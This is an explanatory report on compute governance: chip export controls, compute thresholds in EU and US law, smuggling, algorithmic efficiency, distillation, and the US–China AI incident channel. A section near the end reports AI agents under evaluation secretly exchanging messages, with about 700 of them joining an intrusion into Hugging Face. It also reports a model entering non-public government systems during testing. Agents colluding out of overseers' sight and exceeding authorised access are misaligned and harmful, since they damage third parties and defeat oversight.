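# What compute governance needs around it: international agreements, agreements between AI laboratories, and dispute settlement

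## Compute governance: basic terms and the controls in force

Compute governance means steering the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling who may have the chips it runs on, how many they may have, and what they may use them for. Compute is the processing capacity that trains and runs AI systems, and it comes mainly from specialised chips housed by the thousand in data centres. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced of these chips to China since October 2022. The European Union and California attach legal duties to models that took more than a set amount of compute to train. Some people want to go further and put compute under international supervision. Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that the United States should lead the creation of an international agency to verify compute, as Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio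 (2024) recount in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*.

### What the numbers measure

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is a computation that sets or changes them. Developers usually start with one very large run over text and other data. They then train the model further, which is called post-training. This can use, for example, examples of good answers or reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts are scored and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Inference is running the trained model to get outputs, without changing its parameters.

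Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, to allow an estimate of its training compute. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs at most about 990 trillion FLOP a second at 16-bit precision. Computing capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one such chip. Running at 40 per cent of the maximum speed, a plausible rate for a large run, 16,000 H100s would need about ten weeks. Inference takes much less computation each time, roughly two FLOP per parameter per token. A thousand-token answer from the same model takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, less than a second of one H100's work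 at full speed, but the total grows with the number of users.

People easily confuse a total number of FLOP with a speed in FLOP per second. Even Bernabei and colleagues describe the EU's legal threshold as a number of operations per second, when it is a total over all of training. The distinction matters because laws about models use the total, while export rules about chips use the speed.

### Why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms

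AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are files, as is a finished model, so anyone who has a copy can share it and keep their own. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why this makes them a better target for regulation.

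Large-scale training is detectable because it often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning that a seller or a government can withhold them. They are also quantifiable, since one can count them and add up their capacity. Few firms make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the finest patterns on the silicon. Other companies supply the memory and package the parts together.

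The supply chain extends well beyond those three names. Bernabei and colleagues trace wafers, photomasks and specialty gases to China, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and the metals to an even longer list of countries. But a control needs only one step that nobody can go around, and the governments that host such steps have a power over AI that other governments lack. The United States uses this power most fully. Its export rules cover many chips made abroad, on the grounds that their design or manufacture depends on American technology.

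Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute alone does not determine what a model can do. They recommend leaving small-scale computing out of governance entirely, even though some specialised models with dangerous uses need little compute.

### Visibility, allocation, enforcement

Sastry and colleagues sorted the possible uses of compute governance into three, and later writers have largely kept the scheme.

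Visibility means knowing who is developing what. A government could require cloud companies and developers to report large training runs, or states could keep an international registry of AI chips. A more ambitious option would be to monitor workloads using methods that keep the customer's data private.

Allocation means influencing which systems get built, when, and by whom. Subsidised computing for university researchers is a mild case. The most extreme cases are deliberate changes to the overall pace of AI progress and a joint project in which several countries pool their chips.

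In this scheme, enforcement means using the hardware itself to make people follow a rule. Sastry and colleagues discuss physical limits on how many chips can work together, remote controls built into the chip, and a system that blocks a risky training run unless several parties consent. The everyday meaning of enforcement is broader and also includes fines and sanctions.

They did not endorse the whole list, and said they disagreed significantly about which of these measures, if any, would be desirable. Most of what governments have put into force since then falls under the first two headings. Export rules control allocation by keeping chips from some buyers, and the European and Californian laws provide visibility.

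### Chip export rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, set the current terms for chip exports in two rules issued this year. Both rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 990 × 16, or nearly 16,000.

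The earlier of the two, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January and loosened the regime. Until then officials had presumed that they would refuse a licence to send such chips to China. Now they decide case by case for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, a class that includes Nvidia's H200. The exporter has to certify a good deal in return:

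- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received;
- the sales will not delay orders from customers in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips are what the application describes;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, and the application lists remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

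More powerful chips still face the presumption of refusal. Few chips may be reaching China even under the looser rule. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

Before the second rule, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent one in a third country. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has required a licence since 19 November for chips bound for any data centre that will supply a significant volume of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or the other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million TPP, at one site or across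 sites networked to work as a whole. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. That is a small cluster compared with Meta's 16,000, and at 40 per cent of full speed it would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the total at which European law starts to treat a model as a systemic risk.

Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies run. It also requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that chips will be passed on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent company can avoid this requirement by reporting.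 The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Bureau had never enforced. The repeal also removes that scheme's export control on model weights, the parameters of a trained model.

The Bureau's authority to do all this is open to doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau used to advise that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, and that it had supported a bill in Congress to give it the authority it now claims. The rule is nevertheless in force, and companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on it.

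No law yet requires chips to report where they are. The closest proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Eastland described as cleared for inclusion in the annual defence bill along with two others. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China, for at least 18 months, of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation more advanced than the H200. The Match Act concerns chipmaking machines. None of the three was law when she wrote, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the chances are good. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text of that act that a House committee passed in March. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and it would accept periodic on-site audits in place of electronic tracking.

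Nvidia will require some cloud companies outside the United States to run a tool that confirms which chips they hold and where. This is Nvidia's own condition of sale, so the company can change it. The tool now covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*.

### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a training run or the resulting model is subject to legal duties. The best-known one is in the EU's AI Act. Article 51, as reprinted in DATUREX's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate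 a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can amend the threshold. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the number as a first attempt to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then building.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models start to apply at a second, lower threshold. The Commission's guidelines set it at 10²³ FLOP for models that generate language, images or video and perform a wide range of tasks, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission concedes that this threshold may misclassify some models on either side of it.

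California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, would exceed the EU threshold but not California's. Developers above California's threshold must publish a safety framework and transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day need a law too.

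New York has a similar statute, the RAISE Act, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The federal government has no such threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report plans for training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

None of these laws provides an independent way to check the count. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the European, American and British approaches and found that all relied on developers' self-reported figures.

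### Rule, evidence, judge, consequence

A control can bind someone only if there is a rule that the parties have agreed to or must obey, evidence of what they did, somebody to judge that evidence against the rule, and a consequence if they are found to have broken it. Within one jurisdiction, the state supplies most of this. In California, the legislature set the threshold, developers report, the Attorney General brings the case, a court decides it, and the consequence is a civil penalty, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) describes. The evidence is weak, for the reason Ansari gives, but nobody disputes who has the authority to judge it.

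Export controls apply across borders, and the government that wrote them in effect judges whether they have been broken. The Bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and will consider import restrictions and tougher licensing against them. A targeted country can lobby or retaliate, but it has no agreed forum in which to argue that the Bureau has misread the facts. The stronger state may find this tolerable, but two rivals that had each promised to limit their training runs would be unlikely to accept it from each other.

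Verification is the set of methods one party uses to check whether another is keeping an agreement. Adjudication is deciding whether somebody broke a rule, whichever body has that power. Suppose two states agree to allow no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP without notice, and inspectors find a site that trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in spring, then used the same amount in autumn to train it further. The inspectors can establish these facts beyond doubt, but they cannot say whether this was one run over the limit or two runs under it, because that depends on how the agreement defines a run. California's law adds later training to the total. An international agreement might not specify this, and someone would then have to interpret it.

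Arbitration is a form of adjudication in which the parties choose the judges, usually for a single dispute, and agree beforehand to accept their decision, called an award. In a permanent court, the judges are already in office when the dispute arises. A vote among member states differs more sharply from arbitration, because the voters may have their own interests in the outcome. Arbitrators can take inspectors' findings as evidence and appoint experts to explain them, but they do not normally run the inspections.

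Bernabei and colleagues asked who would serve as verifiers in compute governance and why anyone should trust them. The same questions apply to judges, but are harder to answer. A state that distrusts an inspector can ask for a second measurement, but once it has agreed to accept a tribunal's award, it has given up the right to decide the matter for itself.

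## What compute controls can and cannot do alone

Compute controls can slow a developer that lacks chips. With less compute, a company trains smaller models, runs fewer experiments and serves fewer users, and money does not help if nobody is allowed to sell it chips. The controls also let a government bargain over access to chips, as the conditions on H200 licences show. Very large training runs also become visible, at least to the company that hosts them. Cloud companies already log chip-hours, chip types and power draw for billing, and Ansari considers these records usable for oversight today, although they do not cover chips that a developer owns and runs itself.

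The American controls on China, now four years old, are the only large test of how much difference all this makes.

### The evidence from export controls

China has far fewer AI chips than the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself. Domestic production will not close the gap soon. Epoch expects Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

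Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two counts. The first starts with about 282,000 H100-equivalents that, according to indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, left the legal supply chain on their way to a declared buyer. Epoch reduces this figure to account for false allegations and failed shipments, then scales it up for undiscovered cases, assuming that between 10 and 80 per cent come to light. The second count multiplies the likely number of dealers in China, where selling such chips is legal and dealers will talk to journalists, by the volume each one sells. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but the counts use some of the same cases.

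Two cases account for nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. In March, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting about $2.5 billion of technology, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company still under investigation. If either set of allegations proved unfounded, the estimate would drop noticeably. Still, the trade is almost certainly large. Epoch AI found in customs data that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, but on 3 December he told a Senate committee that he believed it was happening, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes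 Chinese access to US chips*.

None of these figures include chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, which American rules generally allowed until November. Some of these companies seem to depend heavily on rented compute. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas compute, according to The Standard's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say* (2026). Its rival Z.ai has already missed a release date. The unnamed sources for both accounts also blame better American defences against copying, and the rental rule is only weeks old, so the accounts are better evidence of the companies' fears than of the rule's effects.

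### How far behind Chinese models are

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a method from school testing, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek's estimated ability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

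CAISI is part of the US government, one side of the rivalry, but other measurements roughly agree with its findings. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The UK's AI Security Institute compared only open-weight Chinese models with leading closed models. It estimated a lag of four to seven months this summer, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The trend may have reversed since then, as Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months.

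Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found instead that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 and 90 per cent on graduate-level science questions, but 79 and 46 per cent on abstract puzzles that developers cannot see in advance. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek picked for its own report, its model looked only two months behind. CAISI's longer estimate is preferable because CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

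Nobody has measured what the gap would be without export controls, but we can estimate how large a gap a shortage of chips would cause. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute at the frontier grows fifteenfold a year. A rival with the same algorithms and a tenth of the chips would then be log 10 / log 15 = 0.85 years behind, or about ten months. That ratio of chips is roughly right, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute last year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). This crude calculation suggests that a tenfold shortage of chips puts a rival months rather than years behind, and that Chinese companies make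 up some of those months by other means.

Anthropic claims a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if the United States stops both smuggling and copying. It competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so its claim is closer to advocacy than to a forecast.

### Algorithmic progress

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute, through better model designs, data and training methods. Chip controls do not stop this. If a capability takes C FLOP to train today and efficiency improves g-fold a year, it will take C/gᵗ FLOP after t years.

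Estimates of g vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, from a 2024 study. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, or about 2.7-fold a year; *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) re-examines their work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for pairs of models in which a later one matched an earlier one with less compute. It found a median gain of around tenfold a year, but individual pairs ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and it describes the method as quite unreliable.

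The table applies these rates to a capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today. The last column shows how long the training would take on 750 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed, which today is 39 days. The new American rule on rented compute begins at about this number of chips.

| Yearly gain | Basis for the rate | FLOP needed after two years | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Slightly above Ho and colleagues' average | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.3 days |
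| 6-fold | Top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.8 × 10²² | 26 hours |
| 10-fold | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.0 × 10²² | 9 hours |
| 16-fold | A fast case, well inside that paper's range | 3.9 × 10²¹ | under 4 hours |

At all but the slowest of these rates, the training compute needed for a capability falls from ten times the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP to below that threshold within two years.

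*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives two reasons why a constant yearly rate is a simplification. First, progress comes in jumps. The paper estimates a total gain of only about 3,360-fold, most of it from the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Second, the gains depend on scale. For training runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might yield no more than a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in hardware over the same time. The compute needed for a capability may therefore fall more slowly as it approaches what small computers can supply.

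Even so, there are examples of the problem at large scale. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. Within months, R1 nearly matched o1 on some benchmarks. If both figures are right, only o1 would exceed the European threshold for systemic risk.

As training runs get larger, a fixed threshold also covers more models, including unremarkable ones. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues therefore recommend raising the EU's threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶. That would spare many developers some paperwork, but it would also widen the range in which a model can match last year's best without triggering any duties, so no single threshold solves both problems.

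### Post-training and inference

The early compute thresholds date from a time when most of a model's training compute went into one large initial run, but this has changed quickly. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute is divided. They show initial training going from 67 per cent of the total in early 2024 to 7 per cent by the end of 2026, and post-training from about 5 per cent to 55. A law can deal with this by counting all training compute, as California's does.

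Inference is harder to cover than training. If a model solves a certain programming problem in 5 per cent of attempts and software can check the answers, the user can let the model try 100 times. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent, with no change to the model or its training compute. At a thousand tokens per attempt, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for all 100 attempts, or 80 seconds on one H100 at full speed.

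Developers now build this into their products. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, work through many intermediate steps before they answer. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index of AI capabilities has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that this extra training can take little compute.

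*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold laws and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. To illustrate the possible effect, it supposes that a capability might take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ in a model that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. The hundredfold difference is not a measurement, and it would vary widely between tasks. For example, repeated sampling helps little when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one.

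Controls on chips work better than training thresholds for limiting inference, because running a model takes compute every time. Someone with one server can have a model attempt one hard problem a hundred times, but offering the same service to millions of people takes data centres full of chips, which a government can still withhold.

### Training spread over many sites

Large training runs used to need one tightly connected cluster, because the chips had to exchange updates to the model constantly. Reinforcement learning is easier to split across sites. Each site can generate attempts with its own copy of the model and exchange updates only occasionally, so slow connections between sites matter less.

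The American rule on rented compute partly addresses this by counting networked sites together. Suppose a company rents 700 H100s at each of ten sites, which keeps every site just under the limit. Together the sites could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about six weeks, if the distance between them did not slow them down. If ten different operators own the sites, each would have to know about the other nine to realise that a licence was necessary. Ansari notes that software that detects training runs from power use and network traffic also becomes less accurate when a customer divides the work among several providers.

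Splitting a training run across sites has drawbacks, including slower progress and more people who might reveal it. It is therefore more useful for evading a rule that counts chips per site than for overcoming a shortage of chips.

### Distillation and stolen weights

Distillation here means training one model on another's outputs, obtained by prompting it. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had traced over 16 million interactions, from more than 24,000 accounts, to attempts by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to distill its Claude models. The Standard reported that by September Anthropic's count of suspected exchanges had grown to nearly 200 million, and that Anthropic had also named Alibaba and Z.ai. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 model owes its performance to distillation.

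Distillation needs very little compute. Epoch reports that about 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that amount takes 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion, or about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which 100 H100s at 40 per cent of full speed would complete in under six hours. The smaller model must already exist, and its original training took far more compute. After DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, that model scored 94.3 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, against 97.3 for R1, and 62.1 against 71.5 on difficult science questions. A version with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8 on the science questions, so very small models reproduce much less of R1's ability.

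Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that distillation cuts the compute a company with few chips needs by several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. The company still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, and the developer it copies can keep its best models away from the public. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought Kimi K3's results were "impossible to explain through distillation alone" (The Decoder, *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*).

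Theft is simpler. A thief who copies the weights has the whole model without training anything, and needs only enough chips to run it.

A follower that copies the leader also depends on the leader's progress. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing American AI development, argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If that is right, the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than it would if China progressed independently, though nobody knows how much less.

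### Open weights and chips already sold

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. After publication, compute controls can still limit how many copies someone runs, but not who has the model or whether they remove its safeguards.

The clearest recent case is Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model in July, shortly before Moonshot planned to publish its weights. It was well behind the best American models. On 41 known flaws in browser software, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading models, though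 it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison, but the public versions have them on. For a malicious user without special access, the difference between Kimi K3 and its American rivals is therefore smaller than the scores suggest.

Chips also remain usable long after a rule changes. Epoch calculates that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. One per cent of that total, running at 40 per cent of full speed, could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. The new American rule covers some installed chips. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre needs permission if it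 later starts supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. But the United States can enforce this only if it finds out about the change, and it cannot take the chips back.

Older chips matter less as the total stock grows. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the total keeps growing at the same rate, the chips that exist today will make up only about a sixth of it in two years. A register that covered only new chips would then soon cover most of the world's compute. If an agreement slowed chip production, the unregistered chips would remain a larger share of the total for longer.

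### What a permitted system does

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was putting them through a cyber-security evaluation. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

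OpenAI was allowed to own the chips and to train and test the models. The agents did their damage through inference, and no threshold law imposes a duty on inference. A limit on compute could have prevented the intrusion only by stopping OpenAI from training such capable models or from running so many copies at once. Once a developer is allowed to have a system, the system's behavior depends on how the developer tests, contains and monitors it, which a FLOP count does not measure.

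### The argument over compute thresholds

Critics of compute thresholds question whether compute can be measured reliably and whether it shows how capable or dangerous a model is. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* says that companies do not necessarily disclose or even track exactly how much compute they used, and favours a measure that includes inference. Ansari doubts that the EU's threshold separates dangerous models from the rest, or that it will stay useful as the field advances. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, argued that the whole Western approach, from export controls to record investment in data centres, assumes that computing power determines capability. She said a small, skilled team can get around that approach. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, agreed that Moonshot's talent had made up for much of its shortage of chips,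 but pointed out that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad. Kimi K3 is therefore weaker evidence against compute as a limit on capability than it first appeared.

Defenders of compute thresholds claim less for them than critics suggest. Even *Beyond Training*, which is critical of the present laws, considers a threshold a useful first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate the size of a training run before it starts, when there is no model to test yet. FLOP counts are also harder to dispute than test scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro was two months behind or eight, depending on who chose the benchmarks, and a company that faced stricter rules above a certain score would have a reason to make its model do badly. Efficiency gains do not cancel the advantage of having more chips, since the leaders can use the same improvements. Epoch AI concludes that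 compute is still the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier.

On this evidence, a compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which developers must answer questions, but it is a poor test of whether a model is safe. AI Futures Project suggests rules on how companies divide their compute, which regulators would tighten or loosen according to tests of what the models can do. The European Commission's power to designate models below the threshold is a modest step in the same direction.

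### Which limits an agreement could repair

Some of these limits exist because each government controls only its own territory and companies, and an international agreement could partly fix them. Smuggling is the clearest example. The United States prosecutes people for sending chips to China, where selling them is legal. If both countries and the states the chips pass through had agreed to account for their chips, a dealer in Shenzhen would risk action by his own government. An agreement could also define a training run by who conducts it and for what model, so that work divided among ten sites in five countries would still count as one run. It could count post-training compute towards the total and require states to declare large inference capacity. States could also declare chips already sold when the agreement takes effect, though these declarations would be only as reliable as the means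 of detecting undeclared chips.

Controlling distillation and open-weight release would require more of the parties, because both involve companies that gain from the present situation. States could require their developers to block suspicious accounts and could forbid domestic companies to train on outputs obtained in breach of contract. They could also agree to prohibit publishing the weights of models above a certain capability. Such promises could work only for future models, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded or that a thief has copied.

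Governing how permitted systems behave requires different rules. States could use the same treaty to require that AI agents be tested and contained, but inspectors would then have to examine what happens inside laboratories, and counting chips would not help them much.

Algorithmic progress is the limit that an agreement can do least about. The parties could lower their thresholds every year, and some proposals would also ban certain research, but methods already published would remain known. A single server with eight H100s, running for a month at 40 per cent of full speed, performs about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, that server could produce a capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today in about four and a half years' time, and if it grew sixfold every year, in less than three. It would take longer if efficiency gains are smaller at small scales.

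## What international agreements would add

How much an international agreement adds to national chip rules depends on what the parties promise. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 requires them to do little more than talk. At the other extreme, one draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than about a fortieth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

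### The US–China incident channel

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September produced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Each government published its own short text, and the two are nearly identical. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. In the American text, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House promises the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese government promises it "in November 2026". The White House also calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it, and claims that both sides agreed to the term, a claim reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*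 (2026). The Chinese government's text and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) use only "AI".

Neither passage limits chips, training runs or models, gives one government a right to see what the other has, or clearly requires either to use the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would have to be reported or what should happen after an alert. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has said only that either side should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its models.

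Experts disagree about what should trigger a notice. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought both leaders should quickly be told of an incident affecting nuclear command systems. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Triolo's trigger could produce frequent notices between working-level staff, while Chan's might produce one every few years.

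A government can report an incident to another country only if it knows about it. Triolo points out that the United States and China would each need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents at home before the two could agree on a threshold for telling each other. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone's individual records had been accessed. If the service had been Chinese, a warning would have required OpenAI to notice the intrusion and tell Washington, and an official there to judge it serious enough to pass on. Beijing would then have had to believe, without any way to check, that the intrusion was an accident.

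Neither the United States nor China seems ready for such a channel. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, not to the federal officials who would presumably staff the channel. In China, the companies may be the obstacle. Chan told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

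It is unclear whether the AI dialogue due in November took place. The two governments had held a first round in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi then met for an hour on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" the notification mechanism, which is weaker than September's promise to establish one. The dialogue was a separate meeting, which Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed on 24 November as due that month. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, published the same day, gave the date as the 27th. Neither government seems to have published an account of it since.

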